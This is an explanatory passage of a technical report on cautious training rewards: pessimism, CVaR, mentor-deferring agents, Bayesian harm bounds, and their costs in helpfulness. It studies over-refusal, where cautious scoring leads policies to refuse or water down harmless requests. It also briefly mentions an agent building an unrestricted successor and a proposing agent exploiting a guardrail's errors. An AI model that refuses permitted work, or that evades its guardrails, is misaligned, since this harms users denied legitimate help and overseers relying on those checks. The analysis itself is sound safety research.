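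The loss caused by the cutoff depends on how soon the best policy would leave known territory. If it would leave at step T, this loss is at most 2R · γᵀ/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 73 if the best policy leaves at step 100 and about 1.3 if it leaves at step 500.

MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's published code has no HALT state and uses a different penalty from the one in the MOReL paper, so the benchmark results are weaker evidence for the HALT construction than they seem.

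Later researchers kept the basic idea but changed how they used the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to training for real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated that setup in simulation. A larger λ lowered the policy's imagined reward and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns. A narrower gap makes the forecast more trustworthy but does not by itself improve the policy.

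*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain paths with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. This is cautious only if continuing would be worth more than zero. An agent that expects an injury worth −100, for example, would gain by taking an uncertain path instead. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026), Ni, Derman and colleagues drop the penalty and use disagreement among models only to decide where to stop a forecast.

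*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues that the usual estimates of uncertainty stay low even in situations the model was never trained on, because they are computed from the model's own predictions. The paper instead attaches a learned measure of doubt to each predicted state. This doubt compounds from one step to the next, so the agent gives less weight to the later parts of a doubtful forecast.

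### The worst tenth at every step

MOPO's penalties add up along a path. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) multiplies instead when a developer applies it at every step.

Suppose full medical advice starts a treatment with three stages, each with a 10% chance of a complication. The patient suffers the injury, worth −100, only if all three stages have complications, which happens once in 1,000 cases. Every other outcome is worth +10. Partial advice is still worth 5.

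| Rule | Weight on the injury | Full advice | Partial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1% | 9.9 | 5 |
| CVaR of the whole path, α = 0.10 | 1% | 8.9 | 5 |
| CVaR at each step, α = 0.10 | 100% | −100 | 5 |

To apply CVaR at each step, the developer works backward. After two complications, the worst tenth of what can happen at the third stage is the injury, so that situation is worth −100. The worst tenth at the second stage then leads to that situation, so having one complication is also worth −100, and the same reasoning at the first stage gives the whole plan a value of −100. Applying CVaR once to the whole path can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 10, but applying it at each of three steps can multiply it by up to 1,000, which here means treating a 1-in-1,000 path as certain.

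A developer who wants per-step caution without this effect can use a milder α at each step. With three steps, an α of about 0.46 caps the total multiplication at 10, and full advice again scores 8.9. The right α depends on the number of steps, so a value chosen for short tasks will be too cautious for long ones.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent using per-step CVaR with α = 0.10 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5. The loss of 5 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the start, and only 1 in 1,000 even after the agent reaches an unlikely intermediate state.

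### Plans that the agent later abandons

CVaR of the whole path has a different problem. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent whose first action has a 90% chance of a reward of 2 and a 10% chance of a setback. After a setback, the agent can stop and receive 0, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

At the start, the worst tenth of the outcomes consists of everything that can follow the setback. The average in that tenth is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to stop, so it plans to gamble. But if the setback occurs and the agent applies the same rule again, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes averages −2, while stopping is worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

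A rule is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later stage. Using the mean or only the worst possible outcome is time-consistent. Most coherent risk measures are not, according to *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015). This matters for training because the score at the start assumes later choices that the agent will not make. In this example, the CVaR calculated at the start is 0.7, but the agent's actual choices give a CVaR of 0.

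One remedy is to adjust α along the way so that the agent keeps to its original plan. After the setback, α rises from 0.10 to 1, because the agent is now within the worst 10% of outcomes and should average over everything that can still happen. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that this makes planning harder, because the agent must remember how it reached its current situation.

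The other remedy is to apply the risk measure at every step. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes how every time-consistent measure can be built from one-step measures in this way. This form is also more practical, according to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), because the developer can calculate the best policy by working backward from the last step.

Gagne and Dayan compared three versions of CVaR in a small grid. The reward was 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downward. With α = 0.18, the agent that kept to its original plan always headed right. The agent that applied whole-path CVaR afresh at each state started toward the right but turned back after slipping. The agent with per-step CVaR left on the left immediately. At much higher or lower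 values of α, the three agents behaved more alike.

Time consistency is therefore a weak reason to trust a cautious rule. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) presents a method for constructing per-step risk measures that make almost any policy time-consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. A developer still has to ask whether the amount of caution is reasonable. For a single treatment with a known risk of injury, the probability of injury over the whole path is what matters to the patient, and per-step CVaR can exaggerate it enormously.

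### Acting on the worst credible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply caution to complete world models instead of separate steps. Their idealized agent starts with a prior probability for each of a countable set of world models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It then selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Because a single model has to account for the whole path, the worst case cannot use different models at different steps.

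Four world models for the original medical question illustrate the rule:

| World model | Probability | Injury rate | Value of full advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 8.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 3% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 6% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 30% | −23 |

Averaged over all four models, full advice is worth 7.2. With β = 0.85, the agent considers the first two models, values full advice at 6.7 and gives it. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model and values full advice at only 3.4, so it gives partial advice, which it values at 5.

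An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act for it. The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already trust. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible reward in this theory.

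The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes its first occurrence is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of one particular false world model. This model matches reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, the false model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one does, so no amount of data can rule it out. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, and every action that would cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then either finds a better action or defers. Nobody has to describe E in advance or recognize it as dangerous.

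The required caution is extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the experience raises the probabilities of both the true model and its false twin. But the ratio of the twin's probability to the true model's stays the same until E occurs, so w cannot exceed that ratio, which may be very small if E is complicated to describe.

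The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models.
- A program can check whether E has happened within the computing limits of those models.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, although the agent considers zero possible.

To conclude that E will probably never happen, the developer must also trust the mentor not to cause it. If the mentor has already given a certain kind of dangerous advice, that advice has a precedent, so the theorem no longer excludes it.

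The cautious agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. If a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. However, the theorems do not establish how long this takes, and the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

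### Expecting high rewards and fearing a large loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Its agent maximizes the ordinary average over its world models, but its beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards therefore believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so with L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough to make it defer.

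If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event until a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that detects the event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this bound does not depend on the environment's complexity.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. In practice, the agent catches up slowly. The schedule in their theorem starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and each period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps the agent would start such a period about once in 100 steps, and each would last about 230 steps. Mentors would still be in control roughly 70% of the time.

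Their agent is not computable, and they have not tested an approximation. The agent treats beneficial novelty like dangerous novelty, so if a simple program can detect a result that no mentor could achieve, the agent cannot reach that result either. It might also build a successor without its restrictions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) avoids the Bayesian calculation but needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and its bound gets much worse as situations take more dimensions to describe.

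### A bound on the probability of harm

A developer may want only to block actions that are too dangerous and let the policy choose among the rest. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may overrule that member. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound, but one implausible theory could then block every action, so they keep only the plausible theories.

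Their main rule ranks the theories by current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the medical example, the third model has a probability of 8% and the top three total 98%, so its share is 8.2%. The fourth model's share is 2%. With a cutoff of 5%, the rule keeps the first three models and bounds the risk of injury at 6%. With a cutoff of 1%, it keeps all four, and the bound is 30%.

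The true probability of harm stays below the bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

cutoff < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof uses the fact that when the data come from the true theory, Bayesian updating has at most a δ chance of ever lowering that theory's probability below δ times its starting value. If the probability never drops that low, it stays above the cutoff, so the rule keeps the true theory and the bound is at least as high as that theory's prediction. The result holds even when observations depend on each other and on the agent's past actions.

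For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule that selects the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem gives no bound on how much is needed. Both results require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

The researchers tested the rules in a game with ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features were valuable, and an action's average reward was the number of valuable features it had. The game exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 turns each.

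When the cutoff was close to 1, the main rule rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. Lowering it toward 0 made explosions rare, but the rule then blocked almost every action and the agent earned little reward. At intermediate cutoffs, the rule performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so a 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below 0.00005, which is so low that the agent can do almost nothing.

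The game also shows how a risk limit per step differs from one on the whole path. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. At that rate, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%, and keeping the total to 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per action. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, estimates both the immediate hazard of a proposed action and the risk accumulated over the path so far.

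Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. A real system would have to approximate the probabilities of a huge number of theories and search for the most alarming one that is still plausible. If a neural network makes these estimates, the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

The work contributes to a larger proposal called Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI maintains many competing theories to avoid overconfident predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same design, uses a trained predictor as the guardrail. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. This measures relative risk, so raising the probability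 of harm from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 1.1, as does raising it from one in a million to three in a million.

The theorem in the 2026 paper shows that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way if predictions are never rewarded for their effects on the world. The guarantee is relative to what the data and the prior imply, so it doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, such as failing to predict an injury that the data gave no reason to expect. The 2024 bound does cover such an injury, but only if the theory that predicts it was among the candidates from the start.

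## The cost in helpfulness

Training with a cautious reward prevents some harm but sacrifices some helpfulness. A developer can measure this tradeoff by training several policies with different settings of λ (the weight on uncertainty), α (the fraction of worst outcomes averaged in conditional value at risk, or CVaR) or w (the weight on predicted harms). Plotting each policy's average helpfulness against the harm in its worst outcomes gives a curve called the frontier. Its slope shows how much average helpfulness is lost for a small further reduction in that harm.

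### The price of a prevented injury

In the medical example, a policy that always gives full advice (response A) averages 6.7 points and injures 3 users in 100. A policy that always gives partial advice (response B) averages 5 points and injures nobody. Over 100 answers, switching from A to B lowers the total score by 170 points and prevents three injuries, a loss of about 57 points per injury prevented. The averages already count each injury as −100, so the switch makes sense only for someone who would count it as about −157 or worse, which corresponds to the weight of 1.57 found earlier.

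The loss in helpfulness looks larger if the helpfulness score leaves out injuries, as a separate reward model for helpfulness may. A then averages 9.7, and switching seems to lower the score by 4.7 points per answer instead of 1.7.

A policy that chose between A and B by flipping a coin would average 5.85 points, with 1.5 injuries per 100 answers. A good cautious method should beat such mixtures, which requires distinguishing risky questions from safe ones. Suppose full advice injures 6% of users on half of the questions and nobody on the other half. Giving partial advice on the risky half and full advice on the rest averages 7.5 points, more than either original policy, with no injuries.

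*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) makes this comparison with real responses. It pairs a model that rates responses only for helpfulness with a guardian model, and sets a limit on risk. The test used 3,552 pairs of responses in which the more helpful response was less safe. At all six risk limits, the combination did better on average than switching between the two models at random. However, the method chose between existing responses and did not train a policy.

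The effect on helpfulness varied among the training experiments described earlier. CVaR weights made the RAD model less helpful, but power weights did not. The loss on film reviews in the risk-conditioned study could have been due to chance. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues improved true quality because they limited overoptimization.

### A measured frontier

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models at several levels of caution. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost c points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 91% when c is 10. This is the same cost-ratio threshold as before, with a wrong answer as the harm.

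A model with 4 billion parameters gave these results on difficult math problems:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lost about one correct answer for every five errors it prevented. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each error prevented. That loss is large but consistent with the penalty. With a penalty of c, abstaining at the threshold gives up c correct answers for each error it avoids, so raising the penalty from 1 to 10 should lose between 1 and 10 correct answers per error prevented.

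Training can also make a model more cautious than the penalty warrants. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every question and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 under the penalty of 20, so a much better policy existed and training had failed to find it. Even the model trained with a penalty of 10 at one stage abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, though this fell to about 10% later in training. A developer who had stopped training at the earlier stage would have greatly overestimated how much caution reduces helpfulness.

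Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to recover the lost answers by passing each abstention to a less cautious model. On the math problems, this raised accuracy to 90.0% with an average of 1.58 model calls per question. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so nearly 10% of the final answers must be wrong, close to the 11.4% that the model with no penalty gets wrong. The chain therefore restores helpfulness but loses most of the safety benefit. Passing the abstentions to a human expert could avoid this, but it would take up the expert's time.

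This frontier comes from problems with known answers, where the penalty applied to actual mistakes. If the reward were based on predicted harms, the forecaster's errors would reduce helpfulness further.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A cautious policy may also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In 2023, several prominent models refused innocent questions because they contained a word such as "kill". Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for this, and notes that such refusals have since become less prominent.

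The standard tests for over-refusal use safe requests that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes 962 of them from the benchmark OR-Bench and 214 from another, XSTest. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share labeled as either kind of refusal.

The measured refusal rate depends on what counts as an indirect refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user asked for. Partial medical advice could fall under that rule. A cautious reward that moves a policy from A to B might therefore produce a high refusal rate even if the policy never refuses outright.

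Current models do well on the older over-refusal tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The older tests were close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell good models apart. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' own safety classifiers separately from the models' refusals. This matters for training because a different reward would not change a filter outside the model.

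Some over-refusal does come from the reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, score the final answer to a harmful prompt as 1 minus its highest harmfulness rating. A bare refusal scores close to the maximum, and the score gives no extra credit for a more useful answer. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. They also reward the model for exploring harmful interpretations of a dangerous prompt in its reasoning, as long as the final answer is safe, so that it learns to recognize when a harmful interpretation is correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal best among the open models of its size that they tested.

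None of these studies compares aggregation rules. It remains untested whether a policy trained with a lower confidence bound, a disagreement penalty or CVaR refuses more harmless requests than one trained on the mean.

### Making refusal cost something

The closest experiment, *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), varied the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions, about 30% of which had no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. On those, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty for "I don't know" was 0, 0.5 or 1.

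Suppose the model cannot tell whether a question is answerable, but can identify what would be missing if it were unanswerable. With no penalty, "I don't know" earns 0.3 on average, and an attempt earns 0.7 times the chance of solving an answerable question, so the model does better by abstaining when that chance is below 43%. With a penalty of 1, abstaining earns −0.4 on average, so an attempt is always better.

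The trained models behaved accordingly:

| Penalty for an unnecessary "I don't know" | Correct on answerable questions | Unnecessary "I don't know" | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Most of the benefit came from applying any penalty at all. The researchers conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, since the original model got only 48.8% of them right. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% right and almost never abstained unnecessarily, though it also abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions. Compared with that version, learning to abstain lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 10 points, even with the full penalty.

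### False alarms

False alarms in the harm score also reduce helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues compared their harm classifier with the older cost model from Safe RLHF on 1,000 labeled responses, after training both on the same data. The older model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A rule that penalized every flagged response would spare only 44 of the 1,000. The new classifier flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

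The researchers also trained policies with each combination of cost model and penalty method, and had people review the responses:

| Cost model | Penalty method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Older | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of responses that were safe but unhelpful from 4.8% to 7.3% with the older cost model, but lowered it from 9.7% to 3.3% with the new one. The penalty's effect on this share thus depended on the quality of the harm score.

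A large enough penalty weight reduces helpfulness even with a good score. When Pandit and colleagues fixed the weight at 30, every response they plotted was safe, even those to adversarial prompts, but many were rated low for helpfulness. They attribute the low helpfulness to heavy penalties on responses that were safe but close to the limit. They show the result only as a plot and don't give a refusal rate.

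### What a penalized agent never learns

Pessimism can also keep an agent from ever discovering that an uncertain option is good. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two arms of a slot machine, repeated 100 times. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The training data contain only pulls of this arm, so an ensemble of forecasters disagrees about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second pays every time.

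Their alternative trains an agent, without a penalty, to do well on average across the forecasters. The agent remembers what has happened so far, and it learns to try the unknown arm briefly and then stay with the better one. Suppose it needs ten trials. If the unknown arm gives a point with probability 0.1, the agent loses about 4 of an expected 50 points. If the probability is 0.9, it ends up with about 90 points, while the penalized agent still gets 50.

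Ni and colleagues then tested the approach on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. It set a new best average score on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behavior, on 5 of the 7 with mediocre behavior but fairly broad coverage, and on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Its average was lower than the best competing method's in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small in the largest group (80.1 against 83.6) and large in a maze task (28.8 against 64.9). Dropping the penalty is therefore a viable alternative when the data record poor behavior, but it isn't better in general.

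They also added a disagreement penalty to their own method and varied its weight λ:

| λ | Walking robots (D4RL) | Walking robots (NeoRL) | Robot hand | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

(The last two columns leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.) Strong penalties usually lowered scores, most consistently on the poor datasets. But some tasks improved greatly. The score on one walking task rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with a penalty, though the best λ differed from task to task. The comparison also favors λ = 0, because the researchers chose the other settings without a penalty and kept them when they added one.

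However, the unpenalized agent learns by trying things, which is unacceptable if one failure is catastrophic. If each trial of the second arm had a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone, ten trials would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one serious injury. Ni and colleagues accept this. They recommend their method for situations where an agent can adapt during use, and say that developers can bring back penalties where safety is critical. They also chose some settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in the field but is not an option for developers who cannot risk a failure.

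Exploration is also useful only if the agent can use what it learns. In the slot-machine example, ten trials inform the next 90 choices. A chatbot that gives each user one answer and gets no feedback on what happened afterwards takes the risk of experimenting without the benefit.

### Pessimism needs a further premise

The slot machine might seem to be a special case, but Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved something more general. An algorithm has to choose one of k options, and option i has nᵢ recorded outcomes. It picks the option with the highest value of

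average outcome + b/√nᵢ

A negative b gives a lower confidence bound, b = 0 uses the averages unadjusted, and a positive b favors options with little data. The loss is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss of any rule is at least proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the least-tested option, and that every b within the usual confidence margin, positive or negative, achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to that factor. In the worst case, a pessimistic rule misses the least-tested option when it is the best one, and an optimistic rule picks it when it is bad.

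No rule comes close to the best possible result in every environment. For any algorithm that does well in one environment, there is another environment where its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of a rule suited to that environment. The pessimistic rule does well if the data thoroughly cover at least one good option. The optimistic rule does well if the data thoroughly cover all the options worse than some good one, as in the example of the slot machine with a better second arm.

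The case for pessimism therefore needs another premise, such as that the data are equally likely to cover any set of options. If the data thoroughly cover five of ten options, chosen at random, the pessimistic rule has a smaller bound on its loss than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases, because optimism has the advantage only if the data miss exactly the five best options. This result compares bounds instead of actual losses, but in simulations the pessimistic rule also won a growing share of cases as the number of options increased. The argument is fairly strong for a language model because it has an enormous number of possible responses. It fails if the data come from people who consistently chose badly.

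Xiao and colleagues instead propose judging a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. A large loss is acceptable when the best option is poorly documented, but the loss must be small when that option is well documented. A developer who hopes the policy will discover better treatments than the recorded ones may not want to accept a large loss in the poorly documented case.

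For severe harms, a simpler premise is that the known option is already close to the best possible. Suppose partial advice is known to be worth 5, and an untested response could be worth anything from −100 to 10. Wrongly keeping the partial advice loses at most 5 points, whereas wrongly switching could lose 105. In the slot-machine example, the first arm pays 0.5 on average and the second could pay anything from 0 to 1, so either mistake loses at most 0.5 per pull. The theorem gives pessimism no advantage because the theorem also covers environments where the known option is terrible. A developer who knows that the safe response is decent can rule those out.

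### When refusal looks free

This argument works only if the fallback really is decent, and refusal is a fallback that developers can easily overrate. Suppose the forecaster now predicts that in one of the 100 futures for partial advice, the user puts off seeing a doctor and suffers an injury worth −100. The mean for partial advice falls from 5 to 3.95. With α = 0.10, its CVaR is

(−100 + 9 × 5) / 10 = −5.5

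The CVaR of full advice is still −23. If the policy can also refuse to answer, and a refusal scores 0 because it gives no help and causes no visible harm, then refusal has the highest CVaR of the three responses even though it has the lowest mean. A policy that starts out equally likely to give each response and trains on these CVaR scores with β = 10 refuses about 60% of the time.

But a score of 0 for refusal is a prediction that nothing good or bad will happen to anyone the policy turns away. Suppose the developer simulates refusal like any other response, and in 10 of its 100 futures the user goes to a worse source and suffers harm worth −60. The other 90 futures are worth 0. The worst tenth of refusal's outcomes now averages −60, so refusal ranks last and partial advice ranks first. The same training then produces partial advice 85% of the time and refusal less than 1% of the time.

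| Rule | Full advice | Partial advice | Refusal, fixed at 0 | Refusal, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7 | 3.95 | 0 | −6 |
| Lower confidence bound, z = 1.645 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0 | −9.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | −23 | −5.5 | 0 | −60 |
| Harms weighted by 5 | −5.3 | −0.05 | 0 | −30 |

Refusal ranks first under the last two rules when its score is fixed, but last under every rule when the developer simulates its consequences. Even rare harm from refusal can change the ranking. Under CVaR, a single future worth −60 would lower refusal's score to −6 and put partial advice ahead.

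The numbers are invented, but studies of mental-health conversations support the idea that refusals have consequences. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who mention suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for help with self-harm. It distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with the person. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a clinician said that a reply containing only a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can harm a distressed user psychologically and may raise the risk of physical harm. These works rely on personal accounts and argument, so they do not show how often such harm occurs. However, one clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* saw no better way to keep responses ethical than referring people to human professionals.

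Much of the lost helpfulness therefore comes from giving refusal a fixed score of 0 instead of simulating its consequences. That score carries no risk, while every useful answer has some bad outcomes among its possible futures, so the more cautious the rule, the more it favors refusal. The Abstain-R1 experiment corrects part of this problem with a fixed penalty for an unnecessary "I don't know", and OpenAI's safe-completion training does so by rewarding refusals that offer a useful alternative. Simulating refusals could instead set the penalty case by case, so that turning away a frightened patient gets a larger penalty than declining to write a joke.

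Simulating refusals would also let users manipulate the forecast. If a user threatens to follow a stranger's advice unless the chatbot answers, a forecaster given the threat may predict a terrible outcome from refusing, and training would teach the policy to give in. As with the shopping chatbot, the developer can limit this by keeping such claims out of the forecaster's prompt and basing the prediction on what people in similar situations actually do. The forecast also has to include everyone the response could affect. If a user asks for help hurting someone, the victim would suffer the worst outcomes of complying, and a simulation that follows only the user would miss them.

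## Outcomes the forecaster leaves out

A forecast can omit a victim, a side effect or a whole kind of accident. A blind spot is a possible outcome to which the forecaster assigns zero or almost zero probability. Most of the cautious rules described so far use only predicted outcomes, so a response with a blind spot can score better than one whose risks the forecaster predicts.

### Why reweighting is not enough

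Suppose the forecaster does not know that full medical advice (response A) can injure people with a certain condition. All of A's simulated futures are worth +10, although the advice will injure 3% of users and its true mean is 6.7. A scores 10 under the mean, the minimum, conditional value at risk (CVaR) with any α, and the entropic formula with any β. Penalties for spread and heavier weights on harms do not lower its score either. Partial advice (response B) scores 5, so it ranks below A under all of these rules.

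CVaR, the minimum and the entropic formula cannot account for an outcome to which the forecaster gives zero probability, because they only reweight the predicted outcomes. In the entropic formula, giving a missing outcome any weight would incur an infinite KL penalty. None of the three can give a value below the lowest predicted one, however bad the missing outcome is. The bound for harms not yet seen also fails to cover missing outcomes when it is computed from simulated futures.

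The rules give different results when the forecaster assigns the injury a tiny probability instead of none. If that probability is one in a million, CVaR with α = 0.10 raises it to one in 100,000, and A still scores 9.999. The entropic formula scores A at 9.4 with β = 10 and −31 with β = 5, so a small enough β can compensate for a badly understated risk. But with β = 5, B would beat A whenever the predicted risk of injury exceeded about one in two billion, even if that prediction were correct.

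A hundred sampled futures would almost never include a one-in-a-million injury. Deliberately sampling bad outputs and reweighting them can measure small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this approach to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Applied to a forecaster, though, it would still estimate the probability the forecaster assigns to the harm, which may differ from the true probability.

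### Understated harms and missing harms

A heavier weight can offset an understated probability. The weight w needed to put partial advice ahead depends on the injury rate that the forecaster predicts for full advice:

| Predicted injury rate | Weight on harm needed for B to win |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.57 |
| 1% | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 500 |
| 0 | No weight is enough |

The large weights can also make full advice lose on questions where the forecaster predicts the risk correctly. With a weight of 50, full advice loses whenever the predicted risk exceeds 0.1%. If real cases reveal a harm that the forecaster never predicts, no weight will help, and the developer has to add that harm to the forecast.

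### How harms go missing

Forecasters leave out some harms because their training data rarely contain them. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) used a language model to generate possible accidents from aviation incident reports. People file these reports voluntarily, so the collection favors hazards that someone noticed and survived and underrepresents catastrophes. A forecaster trained on such records could learn little about crashes, even if it learned a great deal about near misses.

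A model can also have information about a danger but fail to apply it to the situation. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier language models on hazard analysis for cars. The models wrote plausible accounts of hazards but rated the risks unreliably, and one of the main causes was that they left out details of the driving scenario.

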